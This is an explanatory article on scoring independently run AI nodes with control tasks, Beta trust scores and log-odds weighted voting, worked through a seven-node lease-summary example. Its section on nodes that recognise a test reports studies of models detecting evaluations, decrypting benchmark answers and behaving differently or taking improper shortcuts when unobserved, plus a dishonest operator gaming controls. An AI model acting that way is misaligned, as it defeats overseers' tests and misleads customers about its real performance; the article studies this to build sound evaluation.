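# Weighted voting and drift clustering for scoring the reliability of independent AI nodes

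## Scoring AI nodes when there is no answer key

Weighted voting and drift clustering are statistical methods for deciding how much to trust AI systems that other people operate. An organiser sends the same task to several nodes, which are separately run AI models or agents. Weighted voting combines their answers, giving more weight to nodes with better records. Drift clustering groups nodes by how similar their outputs are, so that a node stands out if it has changed or differs from the rest. The methods matter most for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key.

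### Who runs the nodes

Volunteer computing came first. Its main platform, BOINC, lets scientists send calculations to volunteers' home computers. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counted about 700,000 active devices, all of them anonymous and untrusted, and many liable to disappear without notice. BOINC's basic defence is to send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, the server sends out more copies until enough results match or it reaches a limit. Because this at least halves the network's capacity, the server also tracks each machine's reputation by counting how many of its jobs in a row have passed the check. Once a machine's count passes a threshold, the server double-checks it less and less often. A newer volunteer network, AuspexAI, applies the idea to AI safety experiments and sorts its volunteers into trust tiers that affect how much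 their results count.

Other networks pay their operators. Startups such as Far Labs and Evolving Edge want to rent idle home computers for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, according to Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026). Decentralised networks differ in how they decide which nodes to trust. According to *HadAgent* (2026), itself a proposal for such a network, Bittensor has validators score each node's output and gives more weight to validators who have staked more money. Ritual lets nodes prove that they carried out a computation faithfully, using either special hardware or cryptographic proofs that still take too much computation to be practical for large models. In *Fortytwo* (2025), Larin, Naumenko and colleagues propose that nodes rank one another's answers, with more weight given to rankings from nodes with better reputations.

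Some products query models from competing companies. Microsoft's "Model Council" sends the same research question to GPT and Claude and summarises where their reports agree and diverge. Perplexity's product of the same name queries Claude, GPT and Gemini and uses another model to merge their answers, according to Thomson Reuters. Well-known firms run these models, but the customer still has to decide what to believe when the models disagree.

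### Why nobody can simply mark the answers

BOINC's comparison is easy for a stable numerical calculation, because a small program checks whether the numbers in two outputs match within a tolerance. But if an organiser asks seven nodes to summarise a tenant's duties under a lease, seven good summaries might not share a single sentence, and an exact comparison would reject them all. A lawyer could mark them, but if a lawyer were available for every lease, the organiser would have little need for the nodes. Another AI model could mark them instead, but then someone has to find out how reliable that model is.

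Many open-ended tasks have a right answer. For example, a lease either makes the tenant pay for a broken boiler or it doesn't. Choosing the best slogan for a shop may have no right answer, in which case a vote measures only popularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the central philosophical commitment of the theory of reliable voting is that some fact independent of the voting makes an answer correct.

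### The pipeline

Say the organiser has a queue of leases. It sends each one to all seven nodes and mixes in some control tasks, which are leases that a lawyer has already worked through, so the organiser has a correct answer or a marking scheme for them. The nodes must not be able to recognise the control tasks, or a dishonest operator could save its best model for them. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking decentralised inference, does something similar by using the same message format for live work and checks, so that a node cannot distinguish the two in real time.

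Each node has a trust score, which is the current estimate of how often its work is right. Results on the control tasks update this estimate and its uncertainty. On an ordinary lease, the organiser groups answers with the same meaning and takes a weighted vote. The weight of each node's answer comes from its trust score and is typically the logarithm of the node's odds of being right.

The organiser also clusters the outputs to detect drift and divergence. Drift is a change in one node's behaviour over time, for instance after its operator installs a different model. Divergence is a difference between one node's outputs and those of its peers at the same time. Neither proves a fault, since a node that has drifted may have improved and a node that diverges may be the only one that is right. The organiser therefore gives a suspect node new control tasks and uses the results to update its trust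 score.

This approach combines methods from several fields, and no single published algorithm contains all of it. Control tasks and estimates of individual reliability come largely from the statistics of crowdsourcing, and weighted votes from voting theory. Replication and machine reputations come from distributed computing, and the clustering of free text draws on recent work with language models. Each part rests on its own assumptions, so evidence that one part works does not show that the whole pipeline does.

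### Three meanings of reliability

A reliability score can measure whether a node's answers are right, whether the node runs the model it claims to run, or whether it agrees with its peers. A node can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose seven nodes are asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and five wrongly answer that it is. Those five agree with most of their peers, and each may be running the model its operator advertises. A sixth node runs its advertised model and answers correctly, but agreement-based scoring penalizes it. The seventh also answers correctly, but its operator has replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one, and a control task this easy will not expose the swap.

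*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what ran behind a commercial AI service, lists many ways operators can economise like this, including using a smaller model at busy times, storing weights at lower numerical precision, reducing the reasoning budget and reusing a cached answer to a similar earlier request. If the operator does any of these only occasionally, the customer cannot detect it from the text alone.

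In volunteer computing, some programs return the same answer nearly every time, as checks for prime numbers do. Anderson points out that a cheat could always return that answer and usually get credit. The cheat's machine would mostly be right and agree with the others without doing any of the work. The remedy is to make the program also output an intermediate result from the calculation.

*A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) describes networks where separate evaluator nodes score the answers, because proving what each node ran would take too many resources. This seems sensible for a customer who only wants good answers, but it is a poor choice for a hospital that has approved one particular model and has to show that no other model handled its records.

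### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for letting nodes vote is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and it has two conditions. The first is competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The second is independence: whether one voter is right tells nothing about whether another is. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

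$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. As *n* grows, the total rises towards 1.

With seven independent nodes, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least four nodes are. Exactly four are right 22.7% of the time, five 31.8%, six 24.7% and all seven 8.2%. The majority is therefore right 87.4% of the time, well above the 70% for any one node.

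Even this ideal pool will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, derive the probability that at least two voters end up on each side, which is about 67% for these seven nodes. Being in the minority occasionally is therefore weak evidence against a node. The margin of the vote is more informative. After a 4–3 split, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single node, while a unanimous verdict is right 99.7% of the time. The 99.7% figure holds only if the nodes are independent. Seven copies of one model that always answered alike would be unanimous on every task and right on 70% of them, and nobody could distinguish their unanimity from that of independent nodes by looking only at the votes.

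The theorem also assumes that there are exactly two options and that everyone picks one, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states. Free-form answers don't meet these conditions until someone groups them.

Independence is the harder condition to satisfy. Nodes that never communicate can still make the same mistake because they learned from the same false web page, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from the absence of contact. Much of the theory therefore assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one node's mistakes do not help predict another's. This assumption is easier to work with, but fixing the true answer does not remove the influence of the false web page. Removing it would require treating the tasks that page affects as a separate kind of task. On those tasks the nodes are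 probably wrong more often than right, which violates the competence condition. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because allowing for more shared causes makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this lowers the majority's accuracy. Suppose each node is right 80% of the time on five tasks in six. The sixth task contains a trap, and each node gets it right only 20% of the time. Within each kind of task, the nodes err independently. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of seven is now correct on about 81% of tasks, compared with 87% if all errors were independent. Adding more nodes cannot raise this above 83%, the share of tasks without a trap.

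*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a majority vote among three classifiers to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The classifiers used the same underlying model with different inputs, and individually they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best classifier. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem under weak positive correlation, but the correlation does not look weak, because most of the expected gain is missing. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports highly correlated errors among nine models from seven families.

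### Embeddings and similarity

To group texts by meaning, a computer needs a number for how alike two of them are. The usual route is through an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of a text. A neural network produces the list, having learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. The standard measure, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

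$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "the tenant pays for repairs" has the embedding (4, 3), "repairs are at the tenant's expense" has (3, 4), and "the deposit comes back within 30 days" has (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The first two sentences have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the first and third have a similarity of (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. An organiser who merges answers with a similarity above 0.9 would treat the first two as the same answer.

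Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, apply the same test to reasoning. Their program cuts each agent's argument into steps and merges a step with an existing one if their similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise the step starts a new branch, which shows where the agents diverge. Someone has to choose the threshold, and high similarity doesn't show that a step is true, because two nodes that make the same mistake in similar words will also score as similar.

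### A network of seven nodes

Consider a network of seven nodes, each of which has answered the same 50 control tasks.

| Node | Right out of 50 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 90% |
| B | 40 | 80% |
| C | 30 | 60% |
| D | 35 | 70% |
| E | 35 | 70% |
| F | 35 | 70% |
| G | 25 | 50% |

D, E and F secretly run the same underlying model. The organiser doesn't know this, and sees seven operators with seven names.

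The average is 70%, as in the Condorcet calculation, but the nodes are no longer equally good. If we assume that the observed shares are true accuracies on two-option questions and that all seven nodes err independently, a simple majority is right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than node A alone. The theorem's conclusion that more voters help depends on new voters being as competent as the existing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without this condition, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one.

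Relying only on A would discard any information the other nodes provide, and A may have been lucky, since 50 tasks are a small sample. Weighting is a compromise that keeps the other votes but prevents G, whose accuracy would be no better than chance on two-option questions, from cancelling A's vote. It does less to limit the combined influence of D, E and F. Each was right on 70% of the tasks, and the table doesn't show that all three votes come from one model.

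## Control tasks and the trust score

In crowdsourcing, where control tasks originated, organisations pay large numbers of people online to do small jobs such as labelling photographs. They rarely know the workers, some of whom click at random to finish sooner. The usual check is a control task, called a "gold question" in crowdsourcing, which organisers typically hide among the regular questions, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021).

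*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) derives two requirements for gold questions from a mathematical model of paid annotators. First, each one needs an answer that is certain. If informed people would split 50/50 on a question, a "wrong" answer doesn't show whether the worker thought about it or guessed. Second, gold questions as a group need the same format and distribution as the ordinary work.

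### Making, hiding and rotating controls

Having a lawyer prepare every control lease is reliable but expensive, and for some tasks software can supply the answer. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) asked crowd workers to check logical statements that a program had extracted from online data. A second program found statements that followed logically from existing definitions, and these became test questions with the answer "yes". Other test questions had the answer "no", so nobody could pass by always agreeing.

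Some tasks have no known correct answer. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) collected people's ratings of video calls, and it first ran a pilot study on 90 videos to get ratings it could use as a standard. Five of those videos, covering a wide range of quality, then served as controls. The study also showed people some videos twice to check whether their ratings were consistent.

Controls need checking too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. If 30% of an organiser's controls rejected every correct answer, a node that was right 80% of the time would score 56%.

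Advice on how many controls to use varies. *Swift Linked Data Miner* cites 10–20% of all questions as good practice. For estimation tasks, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb of using the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. For a node that handles 2,500 leases, the first guideline gives 250–500 controls and the second gives 50.

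A node may recognise a control even if it has the same message format as live work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that when the pool of gold questions is small, questions recur and workers flag them. Since the lease network sends each task to all seven nodes at once, the organiser can use each control once and then retire it. Telling crowd workers which gold questions they got wrong can help train them, but the same feedback would show a node's operator which tasks were controls, so the organiser should report only an overall score.

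### Marking open-ended controls

Most research on gold questions concerns multiple choice. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) explains that these methods don't transfer easily to tasks with unlimited possible answers, because it is hard to reason about answers that nobody has given yet. The paper's example is finding a chief executive's phone number, which at least has one correct answer. A lease summary has no single correct answer and can also be partly right.

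The usual solution is a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer must do, with points for each. A lawyer might write this one for a control lease:

| What the summary must do | Points |
|---|---|
| State the rent and when it is due | 1 |
| State who pays for which repairs | 2 |
| State the notice period | 2 |
| Add no duty that the lease doesn't contain | 2 |
| Point out that two clauses contradict each other about the boiler | 3 |

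The contradiction is a planted error. The organiser took a real lease and inserted a clause that conflicts with an existing one, so there is no doubt about what a careful reader should find. Planted errors are especially useful for testing language models, because a model can write a fluent summary of a lease even when the lease makes no sense. But they have to look like mistakes that real leases contain, and they only measure whether a node catches that kind of mistake.

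Crowdsourcing uses similar control tasks to check people who rate texts. In *QAScore* (2022), each batch contained 11 ordinary items and 9 control items, some repeated and some deliberately bad. A careful rater should give the bad items low scores and the repeated items about the same score both times. Raters who passed the checks usually took longer on a batch than those who failed.

A summary that does everything except mention the contradiction earns 7 points out of 10. The organiser can count this as 0.7 of a right answer and 0.3 of a wrong one, or make mentioning the contradiction compulsory and count the whole summary as wrong. If a customer would act on the summary, the stricter rule seems better, since a tenant who doesn't know about the contradiction could end up paying for a boiler.

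### The trust score as a Beta distribution

Let *p* be a node's true accuracy, which the organiser doesn't know. If the results are independent, the probability of any particular sequence with *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones is *p*<sup>*r*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>. Suppose that before any testing the organiser regards every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value after testing is proportional to that same expression. This is a Beta distribution:

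$$p \sim \text{Beta}(r+1,\; w+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

The mean of the distribution is the trust score, and the spread gives the score's uncertainty. Each new right answer adds 1 to the first number, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. Partial credit adds a fraction to both. With partial credit, the interval is if anything too wide, because marks between 0 and 1 vary no more than all-or-nothing marks with the same average.

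Node A got 45 control tasks right and 5 wrong, so its distribution is Beta(46, 6). The mean is 46/52, or 88%, and there is a 95% probability that A's true accuracy lies between 79% and 96%. Node G got 25 right and 25 wrong, so its distribution is Beta(26, 26), with a mean of 50% and a 95% interval from 37% to 63%. The two intervals are far apart, so A is almost certainly better than G. Node B got 40 right, and the probability that A is truly more accurate than B is only about 90%.

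### What precision costs

The margin of error shrinks slowly as tasks accumulate. For a node with accuracy *p* after *n* tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a node scores 80% on 50 control tasks, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 2 points takes more than 1,500.

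Comparing two nodes is harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and will accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of tasks for each node is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For nodes that are 80% and 70% accurate, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or roughly 290 control tasks each. Under the square-root rule, a node would have to answer about 84,000 tasks to see that many controls.

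Giving both nodes the same control tasks can make them easier to compare. If they tend to fail on the same tasks, those tasks cancel out of the comparison. For example, if only the better node is right on 15% of tasks and only the worse node is right on 5%, about 155 shared tasks are enough to tell them apart.

Marking errors, by contrast, increase the number of tasks needed. Suppose an AI marker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. The 80% node will then appear to be right 74% of the time and the 70% node 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the number of tasks needed rises from 290 to about 510.

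### A score that favours recent results

The Beta score gives a result from last year as much weight as one from this morning, even though an operator can change models overnight. An exponentially smoothed score, which Larin and colleagues use in the Fortytwo network, gives recent results more weight:

$$\text{new score} = a \times \text{old score} + (1-a) \times \text{latest accuracy}$$

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The latest accuracy is the share of right answers in the newest batch of control tasks, and a batch can be a single task. Each update multiplies the weight of every earlier result by *a*, so a result loses half its weight in about 7 updates when *a* = 0.9 and in about 69 when *a* = 0.99.

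A shorter memory makes the score noisier. If the organiser updates after every task, the score eventually becomes about as precise as a plain average of (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*) tasks, which is 19 tasks for *a* = 0.9 and 49 for *a* = 0.96, however many controls the node has completed.

Suppose a node has been right on 400 of 500 controls, and its operator then installs a model that is right only half the time. After 50 more controls, 25 of them right, the Beta score falls only from 80% to 77%, while a smoothed score with *a* = 0.96 falls to about 54%. But if the operator had changed nothing, the Beta score would have been a much better estimate, with a margin of error of about 3 points compared with 11 for the smoothed score.

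The organiser can combine the two by multiplying both Beta counts by *a* before adding each new result. With *a* = 0.96, the counts can never add up to much more than 25, so old results gradually lose weight, and the score still comes with an interval. The organiser needs a separate test to decide whether a particular fall in the score is too large to be bad luck.

### Newcomers and specialists

A new node has no record, so under the formula above it starts at 50%, with an interval from 2.5% to 97.5%. Some systems simply give everyone the same starting score. In *Crowdsourcing Controller* (Lesniak and Maistro, 2022), a group of players steers one video-game character. Each player starts with a score of 1, which then changes according to how much they agree with the majority.

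A better starting point is the average accuracy of earlier newcomers. If that was 70%, the organiser can start a new node at Beta(7, 3), which gives the average the weight of ten tasks. Five right answers in a row then take the node to 80%. From the uninformed start, the same five answers would take it to 86%, nearly level with A, even though the lower end of its interval would be only 54%. Using the lower end of the interval to make decisions also helps, because it penalises short records. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) takes a similar approach to selecting crowd workers, with a term that penalises noisy reliability estimates. Newcomers shouldn't start above established nodes with poor records, or operators will abandon bad records and register again.

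Many organisers also set an entry test. In interviews for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), participants described checks such as qualification tests before the work, gold questions during it, and filtering afterwards. *Swift Linked Data Miner* describes a quiz consisting only of test questions, followed by one test question in each batch of paid work. A worker who gets that question wrong loses the pay for the whole batch.

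An entry test is good only at excluding very weak nodes. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a node with 50% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of passing, one with 70% accuracy has a 24% chance, and one with 80% accuracy has only a 63% chance. Retakes make this worse, since a node with 70% accuracy that applies ten times under different names has a 93% chance of passing at least once. To discourage repeated attempts, Fortytwo relies on the amount of computation its entry tests require.

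A single score can also hide a node's weak subjects. Suppose B was right on 36 of 40 residential leases but only 4 of 10 commercial ones. Its overall score of 80% is too low for residential leases and probably much too high for commercial ones. Separate scores fix this, but each rests on fewer tasks, and ten tasks leave a margin of error of around 25 points or more. A reasonable compromise is to start the commercial score from B's residential record, scaled down to ten tasks (nine right and one wrong). Adding the commercial results gives 13 right out of 20, or 65%. The starting point matters less as commercial results accumulate.

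### Controls leak and run out

Answers to public tests leak quickly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub, where a model taking the test can come across them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

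Private leases are safer, but each control still passes through seven operators' machines, and operators can keep copies. Using each control only once solves this, but if a lawyer needs an hour per lease, 290 controls take about seven weeks of full-time work. Random changes to names, figures and wording turn one lease into several controls, although a lawyer has to confirm that the changes haven't altered the answer.

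The organiser can also have experts check selected answers after workers have given them, an option that *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* mentions. In the lease network, a lawyer would mark a random sample of the summaries that nodes had already written for live leases. No answer key can leak, because none exists when the nodes do the work. Each check also benefits a real customer, so the lawyer's time isn't spent only on testing.

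### Easy controls and hard work

The two requirements for gold questions conflict when tasks are open-ended. Organisers prefer controls with certain answers, but even experts are often unsure of the answers to the hardest live tasks. The controls therefore tend to be easier than the work they represent.

Testing nodes only on routine controls can reverse their ranking. Suppose 70% of live leases are routine and 30% are hard. Node A is right on 90% of the routine leases and 40% of the hard ones, while node B is right on 80% and 70%. A looks better on routine controls, but B is right on 77% of all live leases, compared with 75% for A.

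Controls should be a random sample of live work, with extra hard cases if necessary, rather than only hard tasks, and the organiser should weight the results by how common each kind of task is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), tested two ways of predicting how often new models would misbehave after release. One used prompts that had caused trouble before, and the other took a representative sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the sample of real conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predictions from real conversations still included large errors, and one rate was underestimated by a factor of 21. The study concerned misbehaviour,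 but the same reasoning applies to accuracy.

### Nodes that recognise a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to pick out the tests in a mixture of 746 tests and real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The four open models, the kind a volunteer can run at home, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported a similar finding by Neo Research about Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

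How easily a test can be recognised depends on how it is built. Williams and colleagues found that a detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Tests that they built from real conversations were much harder to distinguish, and were labelled as tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

An organiser can't rely on telling nodes that a task is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still judged the situation to be a test 15–55% of the time. Searching answers for remarks about being tested isn't enough either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such remarks as a diagnostic but warns that their absence doesn't show that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal separating tests from real use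 in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that recognition and behaviour change can diverge substantially. When behaviour does change, it can get better or worse. In a small and tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's behaviour barely changed. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but their behaviour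 did depend on what they thought the test was measuring.

The effect may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. An organiser would need to know that before correcting a trust score, and most of these studies measure conduct rather than whether an answer is right, so there is no standard correction.

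A dishonest operator makes the problem worse. Suppose A's operator recognises 80% of the controls and answers those with an expensive model that is right 95% of the time. It sends everything else to a cheap model that is right 70% of the time. A's expected score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the same as the score it achieved, but its customers get answers that are right only 70% of the time.

Marking live work afterwards is the best defence here too, because a node cannot detect which leases will be marked if the organiser picks them at random after the answers are in. The organiser can then compare each node's score on live leases with its score on planted controls. With 50 of each, this comparison would expose A's operator only about three times in four and would usually miss smaller gaps.

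## Turning trust scores into voting weights

Node A was right on 90% of its control tasks and node D on 70%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.7 would make their votes count almost equally, although D makes three times as many mistakes. Bayes' rule gives weights that better reflect this difference.

### Two possible answers

Suppose the question is whether a lease makes the tenant pay for a broken boiler, and the organiser starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. Node *i* is right with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* whichever answer is true, and the nodes' errors are conditionally independent. A node votes yes with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>* if it is no. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by *p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), and each no vote divides them by the same quantity:

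$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{yes voters}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\Big/\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{no voters}}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Yes is the more probable answer when the yes voters' weights add up to more than the no voters', where each weight is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other way of combining them can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush established this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for groups of language models.

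The two answers don't have to be equally likely before the vote. Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that past data can easily show how common each answer is, and that independence is the only truly restrictive assumption. If tenants pay for the boiler in 80% of leases, the organiser adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the yes side before counting any votes.

If we treat the nodes' shares on the control tasks as their true accuracies, the weights are about 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B, 0.41 for C, 0.85 each for D, E and F, and 0 for G. Suppose A and B vote yes and the other five vote no. The result is no by five votes to two under plain majority voting, but yes by 3.58 to 2.95 under weighted voting (adding before rounding). G's vote adds nothing to the weighted total.

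The margin also shows how confident to be. A lead of 0.64 means odds of about 1.9 to 1, so "yes" has only a 65% chance of being right, and the organiser might send this lease to a lawyer. Across all possible patterns of votes, the weighted vote is right 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the plain majority and 90% for A alone. These figures treat D, E and F as independent voters, although they aren't independent.

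### More than two answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to questions with *K* possible answers:

$$w_i=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is the two-answer weight plus ln(*K* − 1). A node's weight is zero when its accuracy is 1/*K*, the accuracy of random guessing.

| Node | Share right | Weight with two answers | Weight with four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
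| A | 90% | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| B | 80% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| C | 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| D, E, F (each) | 70% | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| G | 50% | 0 | 1.10 |

The extra term can reverse a result. If A and B choose one of four answers and the other five nodes all choose another, the five now win by 8.44 to 5.78. Independent nodes that are wrong will usually pick different wrong answers when there are four options, but must agree when there are only two, so agreement among five nodes is much stronger evidence with four options.

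Ai and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, this weighted vote has the highest expected accuracy of any way of combining the answers. The proof assumes that each node's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, which the organiser can arrange by randomly shuffling the options' labels for each question. But shuffling doesn't make errors independent. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, several nodes will choose it wherever it appears in the list, and the formula will give their agreement too much weight. The simple formula above relies on conditional independence, though Ai and colleagues also extend their theory to cases without it.

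### When weights change the result

If all the nodes are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority is optimal. If one node's weight is larger than all the others' combined, the vote always follows that node. Ai and colleagues prove that otherwise the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than any single node. In the lease network, node A would need an accuracy of 98.7% to outweigh the other six on two-answer questions, and 99.995% on four-answer questions.

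A pool of two nodes is an exception to the idea that more nodes help. Liu and Etesami show in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) that when two voters of unequal accuracy, both better than chance, answer a two-option question, the optimal rule always follows the more accurate one, so the other's vote never changes the result.

They also prove that many different sets of weights give the same accuracy, because weights affect the outcome only by determining which groups of voters can outvote which others. Small groups have few distinct voting rules. According to *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules*, four classes of rule cover every potentially optimal rule for groups of up to five, two of which are simple majority and following the best member.

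Weighting therefore helps most when accuracies differ a lot. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows mathematically that, for independent AI judges only slightly better or worse than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over a majority vote grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies. The paper measures this advantage using a bound on the error rate.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice, using weights proportional to accuracy. It compared weighted and unweighted votes among answers produced with different prompt templates in 60 experimental settings. Weighting gained an average of 4.4 percentage points in the 7 settings where accuracies varied most, and 1.1 in the other 53. Even these gains are optimistic, because the weights came from the same questions used to measure accuracy. The study measured variation as the standard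 deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. The seven lease nodes score about 0.17 on this measure, which places them with the 53 settings where weighting helped little. The calculated gain of five points for the lease network is probably too optimistic as well.

Other results vary. Log-odds weights raised the accuracy of nine pooled models from 71.4% to 76.9% in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026). The system in *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) learns which of four AI agents to trust on which kinds of database query. When used to find errors in a benchmark, it had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a majority vote of the four agents, which is a modest gain for a much more complicated system. The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are real errors with the share of real errors flagged.

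### Weights from a short record

The formula requires each node's true accuracy, but the organiser has only estimates. A new node that gets its first five control tasks right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so it would overrule all the others. A node with a true accuracy of 70% has a 17% chance of getting all five right.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which limits the estimates to a fixed range. If the organiser caps estimates at 95%, no weight in a two-answer vote can exceed 2.94. Clipping is crude, though, because a node that scores 5 out of 5 gets the same weight as one that scores 500 out of 500.

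Shrinkage uses the length of the record. It pulls each estimate towards a starting value, and pulls hardest on the shortest records. Berend and Kontorovich show how to do this with a Beta distribution. Suppose the organiser's beliefs about a node before testing follow Beta(α, β), and the node then gets *r* control tasks right and *w* wrong. If those starting beliefs match how accuracies really vary among nodes, the best possible weight is

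$$w_i=\ln\frac{\alpha+r}{\beta+w}$$

This is the log-odds of the mean of the trust score's Beta distribution, so the organiser needs no further calculation to allow for uncertainty. The newcomer's weight is ln 6, or 1.79, if the organiser starts with a uniform distribution, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible, and ln 4, or 1.39, if newcomers start at Beta(7, 3). With the uniform start, A's weight falls only from 2.20 to 2.04 because A has a longer record.

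Even 50 control tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for A's accuracy, 79% to 96%, corresponds to weights from about 1.3 to 3.2. In the vote where A and B said yes and the rest said no, yes was the better answer only if A's true accuracy was above 83%.

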